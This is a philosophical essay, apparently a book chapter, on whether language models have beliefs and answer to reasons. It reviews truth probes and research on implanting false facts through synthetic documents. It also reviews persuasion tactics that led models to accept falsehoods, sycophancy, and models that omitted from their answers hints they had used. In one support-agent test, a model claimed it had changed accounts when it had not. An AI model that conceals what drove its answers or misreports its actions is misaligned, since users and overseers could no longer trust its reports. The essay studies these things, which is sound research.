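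Accuracy requires the state to mark "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false, and to be right about most other things the model has had every chance to learn. Davidson's interpreter would likewise start with easy questions, such as whether it is raining, and leave harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on false texts might reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against this because reasonableness is hard to test and true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones.

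Coherence concerns how the marks fit together. If the state gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation about 0.1. It should also give a rephrasing the same probability and assign consistent probabilities to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". We can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that marked both "It is even" and "It is not even" as true would be incoherent.

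Uniformity means that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the sentence. A state would fail this requirement if a high reading meant "true" for "Paris is in France" but "false" for "Paris is not in France". It would also fail if the same reading method worked for sentences about cities but not for sentences about penguins. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, which seems right, because a person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and penguins in different ways would still have both kinds of belief. A lack of uniformity makes it harder to read a model's beliefs in new areas, but it is only weak evidence that the model has no beliefs.

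Finally, the model must use the state. If researchers change the state so that it marks "Paris is in France" as false and its negation as true, the model should leave the Eiffel Tower out of a plan for someone's week in France. Use is hard to test in general, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. An honest guide and a joker may share a true belief about where the cathedral is, but the joker will use it to send tourists the wrong way.

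### How a truth probe works

Most of the research relies on probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations. To make a probe for truth, a researcher would usually proceed as follows:

1. Collect some statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and label them.
2. Feed each statement to the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually those for the last token, since by then the model has processed the whole statement.
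3. Set some statements aside. On the rest, adjust the probe until it separates true from false as well as it can, using only the recorded activations.
4. Test the probe on the statements set aside.
5. Test it on other subjects and other forms of sentence.

A common kind of probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further h lies along that direction, the likelier the probe makes it that the statement is true. Suppose, absurdly, that the model had only two activations per token. If h = (3, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, then w·h is 2 and p is about 0.88. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

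The probe never receives the statement itself, so if it does well at step 4, the activations must carry information about which statements in that collection are true. This is far from showing that the model has beliefs, because in any usable collection many other properties coincide with truth. For example, the true statements may also be the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners accept.

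### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

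It is easy to see how this could happen. Imagine a probe that has learned only whether the places in a sentence usually go together:

| Statement | Actually | Do the places go together? | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | yes | true |
| Paris is in Japan | false | no | false |
| Paris is not in France | false | yes | true |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | no | false |

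This probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly, so it scores 50% on an even mixture of the two. A researcher who tested it only on affirmative sentences would think it was perfect.

Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a probe without labels by requiring consistent answers, so that the probabilities it gave to a statement and its opposite added up to about 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. Consistent answers don't show that a probe tracks the truth, because a probe that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would also give them.

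Later studies suggest that the failure depends on which layer of the network is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts did almost perfectly on them from the fourth layer onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on a measure for which guessing scores 0.5, which means they nearly always ranked a false sentence above a true one. A probe that reads associations between words would do the same. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative sentences worked on negated ones too. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had earlier found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers. Perhaps the network computes whether Paris goes with France before it computes the effect of "not" on the sentence.

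*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that whether a probe generalises to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. If so, a probe's failure on a weak model might be an accurate finding, because the model may have no state that separates truth from familiarity.

Models' representation of truth has turned out to be only partly uniform. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes some directions that indicate truth across many domains and others that do so in only one. The general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but intervening on the domain-specific ones affected its behaviour considerably more. Even then, the intervention seemed to change the model's confidence in answers it already had right rather than correct wrong ones. These findings are compatible with the model having beliefs, though they don't show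 the single truth marker that a researcher would like to find.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a theory of why a text predictor would separate true from false. It analyses a miniature network in which a certain internal quantity is smaller after a true sentence than after a false one. Because the network rescales its activations, this difference makes it predict the next fact more confidently after a true sentence. The separation appears even if the network has trained only on true sentences. But a sentence counts as true here if it pairs things as the training text does. The theory therefore explains how a network could come to track truth where the text is reliable, but doesn't settle what happens where it isn't.

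### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe may decode information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Similarly, a doctor can tell from a blood sample that a man has drunk coffee, but the man doesn't rely on the traces in his blood to know that he has.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain this worry with the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. Probes identified the contents of the squares with an error rate of only 1.7%. But suppose the activations merely recorded the moves, and the probe had picked up the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe could then have worked out the board for itself, even if the network had no representation of it. (This is one reason to prefer very simple probes, which could hardly learn Othello.)

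We can test whether the model uses this state by changing the activations. In the two-number example, subtracting 2w turns h from (3, 1) into (1, 3), and the probe's probability drops from 0.88 to 0.12. If the model uses the state, its output should change to match, as the Othello network's output did in a test of this kind.

Marks and Tegmark tried the same thing with truth. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along the direction they had found, and measured how its answer changed. As *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they moved activations both from true to false and from false to true. Random damage might well make a model worse at recognising true statements, but it wouldn't normally push the answers in whichever direction the researcher chose. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language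 Models* (2025) proposes also comparing the effect on the correct words with the effect on random ones. If both become more likely by the same amount, the intervention has probably shifted the model's output in general rather than anything specific to truth.

Some of the clearest results come from small artificial worlds, where researchers can calculate what an ideal reasoner should believe. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a network observed interacting agents, and the experimenters replaced its internal state with one from a different sequence of events. The network then predicted the next events in that other sequence almost as well as an unaltered network did. Mixing the two states produced intermediate predictions. Degrees of belief should work this way, and the results would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised which output went with which input.

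But the objection has some force against probes that nobody has checked in this way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares the directions that probes find with the directions that affect a model's output when researchers intervene on them. In one test, the experimenters replace the component of a model's activations along some direction for one person with the same component for another. If the model uses that direction for birth years, the decade of birth it predicts should move towards the second person's. The paper concludes that probes trained without regularisation, a standard penalty that keeps their weights small, favour features that fail this kind of test, so a probe can be accurate without finding a direction the model uses.

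Successful steering also has limits as evidence of what a model represents. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that if adding some direction makes a model more honest, researchers have found a way to control honesty but haven't yet shown that the model itself represents honesty and computes with it. To show that, they would need evidence that the direction works in new situations, affects little else, and combines properly with the rest of the computation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a case where steering failed to generalise. A direction that made a model answer "yes" to questions in a simple context had the opposite effect on questions about chakras after a long conversation about them.

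Interventions can therefore answer the objection, but only for one state at a time. They also don't resolve the earlier difficulty, because showing that a model uses a state doesn't show whether the state marks what is true or merely what people say.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can separate truth from what the text says by writing the text themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events, or were technical falsehoods that take some knowledge to spot, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity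 follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

One of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues tried to implant in a language model was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. In one method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. Another language model used the description to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text. They also put a marker at the start of each invented document so that the model would learn the fact without bringing it up in unrelated conversations. The documents cost about $80 per fact. They compared this method with giving the model the most persuasive of 20 prompts and with editing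 the weights that link a subject to what the model says about it.

To measure generality, the researchers gave the model tasks where the fact was relevant but wasn't asked about, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous cases were discarded. Both the documents and the prompt produced beliefs that carried over to these tasks, except for the most absurd facts. Editing the weights mostly failed. Training on paraphrases of the original description, instead of on varied documents, worked about as well for direct questions but much less well when the fact was only indirectly relevant.

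Prompting was less robust than training on documents. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked each model to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Models that had only received a prompt often gave the fact up. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Letting Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in this way, think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

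One exception is a model trained to accept the inverse cube law, which used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage stating it. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this is a failure of coherence, and it is hard to say whether such a model believes the law.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal states, using a probe trained on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. They applied it to the implanted facts and counted a success when the probe classified the false statement as true and the corresponding true one as false. By this test, both the documents and the prompt worked for most facts. But the model gave up the beliefs that came from the prompt when it was questioned. An ordinary truth probe can therefore give the same reading for a claim that the model defends under questioning and for one that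 it abandons. Perhaps such a probe detects what the model is treating as true for the moment, as people do with the events of a novel while reading it.

A harder test used a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, in which the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. The test also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. If any single direction separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, the probe had a good chance of finding it. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

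Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can detect a statement without the model disbelieving it. The invented documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement was. If someone remembers learning an odd fact from an excited teacher, a brain scan might pick up the oddness without showing that he doubts the fact.

To check whether the trained models were playing a part, the researchers instructed an untrained model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on simple questions but badly when told to examine its own reasoning, whereas the trained models mostly held firm. This counts against deliberate pretence of that kind, but it doesn't exclude every sort of role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that deciding whether a model believes an implanted fact is essentially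 the same problem as deciding whether it believes anything else.

Later experiments found weaker beliefs. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers used synthetic documents to train models to accept whatever facts their prompt listed. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models gave up the beliefs when someone argued against them over several turns. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to implant an attitude by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming the tests used in training, as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped that accepting this would keep the model from behaving badly in other ways after it learned to game tests, but it didn't.

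This suggests that a model's inner states follow its training text, even where the text is false. Slocum and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Repeating the claim clearly and consistently mattered more. But this doesn't show that the states aren't beliefs. A child whose cookbooks all said to bake cakes at 450°F would believe it too, and we would say she was wrong about cakes, not that she only had views about cookbooks.

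### Representation without settled action

Whether a state is about cakes or about cookbooks is a question for theories of representation. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from the main theories and argue that language models satisfy each of them:

- The system's inner states carry information about the world.
- They cause its behaviour.
- They combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
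- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- A process of selection produced them.

Probes are evidence that the states carry information, and interventions are evidence that they cause behaviour. As evidence of reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model answers some questions by combining separately stored facts. The same internal features became active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a grid of numbers and examples that used only northerly or easterly directions. The model could then identify southerly and westerly directions, which suggests that its representations of the four directions are correctly related to one another.

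The argument from selection is less secure. On the theories in question, a state represents whatever it had the function of tracking when selection favoured it. Evolution favoured a perceptual state in toads that responds to small, dark, moving objects because such objects are often flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects among a network's weights in a similar way, and that tracking the world helps the network predict text. That is plausible, but where the text and the world disagree, this training rewards predicting the text, so one could conclude that the network's states have the function of tracking what people write. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the toad's state represents flies or just small dark things, and nobody thinks this shows that toads represent nothing. Further training that rewards correct answers would also favour states that track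 the facts. Still, selection alone doesn't settle whether the states represent the truth or what people say.

On most theories, including Fodor's, a belief must not only represent something but also work together with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models meet this second condition suggestive but not decisive. They reject the objection that models can only produce text, since a person whose whole life took place in text messages could obviously have beliefs. Programs that write software are stronger evidence, because they break a large task into parts, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. But a user sets these programs' goals, and a new session typically begins with no memory of the last. Their behaviour may also come from a mix of tendencies left by different stages of training rather than from a stable set of desires.

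Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. One reply is that each conversation involves a different believer. Another is that the model has one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. An interpretationist would have trouble choosing between these replies, because both fit the same behaviour, but a representationalist can at least try to check. A model might tell one user that Paris is in France and another that it isn't. If an inner state that marks "Paris is in France" as true stayed the same in both conversations, that would support the idea that the model was telling at least one user what they wanted to hear. If the state changed too, the model would be more like two people who disagree. The finding that representations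 can shift dramatically over a conversation suggests that this sometimes happens.

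## Whether language models respond to reasons

A language model might have an inner state that marks "Paris is in France" as true, and use it to plan someone's holiday. That wouldn't be enough for knowledge by Sellars's standard, because a knower must also be able to justify what she claims. McDowell requires her to respond to reasons as reasons, and Brandom requires her to answer for her claims when people challenge them.

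These demands have consequences that we can check, although no experiment measures whether someone is entitled to a claim. If Anna carries the vase to the window and shows Ben that it is green, he should stop saying it is red. If she only tells him that a real friend would agree with her, he shouldn't change his mind. If seeing the vase in daylight persuaded him, he should say so when she later asks what did. A model that did none of this would hardly be a candidate for a standing in the space of reasons, though doing all of it might not be enough.

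### Pressure without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk language models out of five claims: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid rather than Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief "core" if so many others depend on it that a believer will normally keep it even when she can't answer an argument against it. They offered no evidence against any of the five, and used four kinds of pressure instead:

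- Relational pressure appeals to friendship and trust. The user asks the model to take a risk and stop hiding behind its training data.
- Epistemic pressure attacks the model's claim to know anything. It has only its training data, which it can't check, so it should be equally uncertain about everything.
- Concession exploitation takes something the model has already admitted and stretches it to cover the claim.
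- Meta-argumentative pressure comments on how the model argues, for example by complaining that it always concedes a little and then finds a graceful way out.

A model gave way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement. Admitting uncertainty while still affirming the true claim didn't count.

All eight models in the first group, which were available in October 2025, came to accept false claims, typically within three to eight turns. Relational pressure was enough. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain on the grounds that friends should trust each other. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat and described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp in a vast room.

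The eight successors, tested in February 2026, included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some resisted appeals to friendship, pointed out the manipulation, and held firm even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way only to a longer argument, conceding first that their confidence merely reflected their training data, then that they couldn't justify rejecting any particular claim, and finally that they couldn't rule out 2 + 2 = 5.

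These results show that the models can fail in this way, but they don't measure how often this happens. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so at least once. They don't separate endorsing a falsehood from suspending judgement, and they didn't try the same script on people. They also describe the procedure inconsistently, saying in one place that a run stopped when the model gave way and in another that it continued for all 20 turns. They conclude only that the models didn't always protect these claims under these conditions. They allow that a model may sometimes have been playing along, although their prompts discouraged this and they excluded answers in which a model openly did so.

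Still, the October models clearly failed, because friendship is no reason to believe anything about Spain. According to Sokol and colleagues, the February models held on to a claim when they had a rebuttal and gave it up when they didn't. That might sound like responding to reasons, and plenty of philosophy students can't answer a sceptic either, but responding to reasons includes weighing them. Anyone should be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any premise about what training data can justify, so the sensible reply is that something must be wrong with the argument, even if one can't find it. Some models seem to have tried this for a while. In one prompt, the user complains that the model admits it doesn't know the claim but keeps "every practical implication of knowledge", a position in which many people would be happy to leave a conversation with a sceptic.

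### Revision under good evidence

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on that test, but it would also reject valid corrections. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore challenged seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. The user demanded a different answer without giving an argument, sometimes claiming expertise or naming a textbook. A model could tell the two situations apart only by looking at the question again, or perhaps by recognising the textbook, since the user named real textbooks when he was right and invented ones when he was wrong.

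Basta and colleagues borrow two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how ready she is to say yes. If H is the proportion of correct challenges that the model accepts and F the proportion of mistaken ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a readiness to give way, and a positive c a reluctance. Three invented models show the difference:

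| | Accepts correct challenges | Accepts mistaken challenges | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pushover | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Stubborn | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The stubborn model resists mistaken users far better than the pushover does, but it is no better at telling who is mistaken.

Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, gave way in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. The two versions of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recent model, gave way to a mistaken user at most 25% of the time, and their d′ was between 1.5 and 1.8. Three small Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a d′ below 0.9. When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models became more ready to give way and four of them became worse at discriminating. More forceful wording generally made little difference, but it made the GPT-6 models less likely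 to give way.

The GPT-6 models may simply have been less sure of the answers they got wrong. Basta and colleagues made this less likely, but didn't rule it out, by using only questions that a model answered the same way four times. Even if the models were less sure, this is a weak objection, because being less sure where one is wrong is already a way of being sensitive to the reasons.

Changing an answer can also be reasonable when the new answer turns out to be false. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 90% sure of one. A source that is right 80% of the time, and reached its view independently, supports the other. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on the model's answer become

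(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 9/4,

so the model should keep its answer but be only about 69% sure. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds fall to 9/19, or about 32%, and the model should switch.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for this sensitivity in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions that the models answered correctly and added a statement supporting a wrong answer. The models followed a source more often when told it had a better record of being right. Textbooks and experts swayed the models more than the user's own opinion did. When the user backed one wrong answer and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

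The models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user, seems to come from treating what the user says as evidence and giving it too much weight. They followed the user's false belief about as often when the researchers told them that only an independent grader would see the answer, which counts against the usual explanation that models agree to win approval.

It may therefore be hard to make a model less sycophantic without also making it worse at learning. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and the added statement gave the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 hardly distinguished a textbook from someone's hunch, and Sonnet 5 distinguished them rather more, although Opus 5 would score much better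 on a measure that counted only how often a model gives in to the user. Shapira and colleagues also took two small models and, in each, set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophancy. The models then gave in to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When Basta and colleagues told Llama to revise its answers only on evidence, it gave in to mistaken users who claimed authority 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it accepted correct challenges from such users only 38% of the time instead of 99%.

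Models usually adjust their estimates in the right direction when they are given evidence rather than somebody's word. In an experiment reported in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within a day. Slightly, moderately and much worse breathing raised its estimate by about 16, 31 and 45 percentage points on average, and irrelevant information hardly changed it. (The title reflects other results, and even here the model reacted more strongly to bad news than to good.) The models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones, though the size of the change varied considerably between models. Exact calculation is harder for them. *From Prompts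 to Posteriors* (2026) finds that models depart widely from Bayes's theorem when they answer at once, and much less when they can reason in writing first. Most people can't apply Bayes's theorem in their heads either, so this seems a much less serious failing than giving up arithmetic.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

If asked why she thinks the neighbourhood is dangerous, Ingrid might well cite the crime figures rather than the black cat. Researchers can check whether a language model misreports its reasons in this way more easily than they can check a person.

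Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours option C. If the model switches to C more often than its answers would vary without the hint, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. A mention doesn't prove that the reasoning is complete. But if the hint changed the answer and the reasoning presents C as the result of a calculation, the reasoning leaves out what determined the answer.

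According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an experiment in 2025 found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged such hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* reports newer measurements on models whose weights are public, and compares the reasoning that a model writes first with the answer that it then gives the user:

| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---:|---:|
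| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The totals depend heavily on the method used to measure faithfulness. One automatic method classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another 82.6%, and they differed by 43 points on hints about what the user believed. The difference between 39 and 93 is therefore not good evidence that models have become more honest. But the gap between reasoning and answer is too large for differences in method to explain, and it matters because the answer is where a model gives its reasons to the user. A user who sees only the answer gets an argument for C and no sign that the hint influenced it.

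Asking directly works better. After a model had changed its answer in response to a bare assertion, a claim of authority or repetition, Basta and colleagues asked it whether the user's message had caused the change. Most models did not acknowledge the message's influence in fewer than one case in ten, but Ministral 8B failed to do so in 30.5% of the cases where it had abandoned a correct answer. These figures are rough, since human coders often disagreed about how to classify the replies. The test is also easy, because the model gave its second answer only because the user objected, and the objection is still in the conversation.

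People misreport their reasons too, often without realising it. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and none mentioned the position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation.

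A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning and supplies a calculation instead is doing something similar. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, usually mentioned the hint while reasoning and then omitted it from the answer, like a pupil who copies from a friend and writes out some working for the teacher. This is worse as testimony to one's reasons, but it shows that information about the hint was available to the model when it answered, whereas information about position apparently wasn't available to the shoppers.

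Excluding everyone who confabulates from the space of reasons would exclude almost everyone. Sellars and McDowell need only say that people can often give their real reasons, and can usually act on it when they learn that they were wrong. For example, a shopper who hears about the experiment can go back, swap the stockings and compare them again.

### Describing a revision without making it

Someone can also say all the right things about reasons while those reasons have little effect on what she claims. Muhammad argues in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that language models do this. The evidence is a single exchange with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025, which began with the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

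Claude opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because adults should be free to choose and partly because these programs give lonely people "genuine comfort". Muhammad treated these as commitments of the kind that Brandom's scorekeepers record, and tested them. Muhammad first told Claude to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that all three were serious but kept its conclusion, since governments regulate social media rather than banning it. Muhammad then stipulated that long-term studies had found that the programs made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude replied that this would contradict its claim about comfort, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never said that its earlier claim was false. Muhammad concludes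 that Claude described what a rational person would revise without quite revising anything itself.

The complaint about the new vocabulary is fair. If a company manipulates lonely people for profit, their freedom to choose is a weaker argument against a ban, and Claude never reconsidered that argument. The complaint about the studies seems less fair, because nobody had shown Claude any studies, and a careful person would also say "if that's right, I'll have to think again". If Claude had dropped its claim as soon as a user asserted something, Basta and colleagues might have judged it too easily swayed. Muhammad replies that Claude used caution to avoid accepting the new claim and its consequences, and that caution itself isn't the problem. This reply would be more persuasive if the prompt had contained some evidence.

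Newer results suggest that the fault Muhammad noticed is real but not universal. When Shapira and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 a credible source, it changed its answer nearly every time, rather than only remarking that a reasonable person might reconsider. But *DERELAB* (2026) reports a pattern much like the one Muhammad describes. Several models correctly said that new information weakened a conclusion, yet still said in the same turn that the conclusion followed.

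Muhammad considers the objection that most people would have done no better than Claude, and answers that people belong to a practice in which others can hold them to what they said. That may be true, but it changes the argument, because the difference between Ben and Claude would then lie in what happens after the conversation, and no test of Claude's answers could reveal it.

### Knowing the rules and breaking them

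Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, makes the stronger claim that what a chatbot reports is never the basis for what it does. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including the obscure ones, and then play an illegal move. It can apologise for a mistake and then repeat it. Broersen accepts that such a program has knowledge in the loose sense in which a book contains knowledge.

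Broersen argues that the chess rules a language model states and the moves it plays both come from patterns in human writing. They usually match because human authors play by the rules they describe, not because anything in the program connects them. To show this, he imagines training a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would learn to state the wrong rules and play legal moves, and wouldn't detect any conflict. More training on ordinary books makes the rules and moves match more often, but he thinks it only hides the missing connection.

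His thought experiment shows that a model's behaviour can fail to match its statements, but not that the two are always unconnected. Many English speakers learned at school never to end a sentence with a preposition and still often do, but other rules they can state may still guide what they say.

There is also evidence against the word "never". The model that learned from invented documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F also used that temperature in code for an oven. Broersen admits in a footnote that a chatbot's behaviour depends on the instructions in its hidden prompt. A model's written reasoning can affect its later output in a similar way. If a model writes that bishops move diagonally before it chooses a move, it computes the move from text that includes that sentence. This may be why writing out the steps helped the models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

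The evidence supports a more modest version of his claim. Basta and colleagues also had the seven models act as customer-support agents, which could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the customer. Ministral 8B told 20% of the verified customers that it had made the change when it hadn't. Five of the other models never changed an address, or claimed to, without verification, and they made the change for at least 98% of verified customers. One of those five was Llama, which had abandoned its correct answers almost every time. Its actions here were more reliable than its statements, so what a model says under pressure can be a poor guide to what it will do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) proposes a way to find where such links fail. It compares changes in the belief that a model states, and in the belief that a probe reads from its activations,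 with the change that Bayes's theorem requires.

Broersen answers the objection that people are inconsistent too. When someone tells a person that she isn't doing what she says, she makes excuses, thinks about it, and eventually changes her behaviour or her opinion. A chatbot, he says, apologises only because its training rewarded apologies. Programs that write software now make some corrections of this kind, but usually only to the program they are working on. A chatbot that admits an illegal move may put the piece back and then play the same kind of move in its next game.

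### Could training be an initiation?

Even if models came to weigh evidence well, ignore flattery and report accurately what influenced their answers, Sellars, McDowell and Brandom could still ask whether the models had entered the space of reasons or only learned to produce what people inside it produce. McDowell thinks that children enter it through an upbringing that gives them a second nature, which raises the question of whether training could do the same for a network.

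The best argument that a language model could respond to reasons starts from the tradition of reasons that, on McDowell's view, a child inherits with her language. Language models train on far more of that tradition than any child hears. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that training on language makes an enormous difference. He points out that the only AI systems that reason reasonably well across many different subjects are those that have trained extensively on it. He thinks this is because language leaves out nearly everything except what people care about. Thirty seconds of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, almost as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. If learning a language does pass on standards of reasoning, one would expect systems trained on language to reason better, as Rothschild observes, though he isn't writing about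 the space of reasons, and good inference isn't the same as entitlement.

The objection that training is only drill fails because Sellars's Jones also started with drill. If drill could lead to knowledge in Jones, we need a reason to think it can't in a network.

Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, argues that using a language means following rules, which takes more than behaving regularly. People learn to follow rules because others treat what they do as right or wrong, and praise or blame them for it. We can't hold a machine responsible in this way, because it can't appreciate anything we do to it as a punishment or a reward. Sambrotta concludes that current models aren't language users, but he leaves open that later systems might be.

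This argument relies too much on punishment. A pupil can learn long division from a teacher's ticks and crosses without suffering, and developers correct models in a roughly similar way. The argument also fits awkwardly with Sambrotta's own view that nothing inside a speaker makes him a rule-follower. He borrows Wittgenstein's remark that God couldn't have seen in our minds whom we were speaking of. It is odd for him to then give so much weight to a capacity to feel punished, since that is also something inside the speaker.

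The case for answerability is stronger when it doesn't depend on suffering. When Ben tells Anna that the vase is red, he remains responsible for the claim. She can come back tomorrow and complain, and if he is often careless, people will stop asking him. He knows this, so he has a reason to check before he speaks. Training a model involves nothing like this. When developers correct a model, they replace one tendency with another, but nobody retracts a claim. In a passage that Muhammad quotes, Brandom denies that any pattern of moves by a single individual could be enough for commitment, because commitments exist only where other people can attribute them and hold someone to them. McDowell would add that a child already sees things, wants things and gets frightened before she can talk, so her upbringing transforms a life she is already leading, whereas a network has no such life.

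A man whose memory lasts only ten minutes is a problem for part of this argument. Nobody can hold him tomorrow to what he said today, but within a conversation he can give reasons, see that Anna is right, and withdraw a claim. It would be false, and cruel, to say that he was only making noises. A defender of answerability can reply that he learned to do this before he lost his memory, among people who did hold him to things. His case would then show that someone can stay in the space of reasons without lasting answerability, but not that anyone could enter it that way. This reply is reasonable, but if the man and a model could respond to every challenge equally well, the defender would have to explain why his past still made such a difference.

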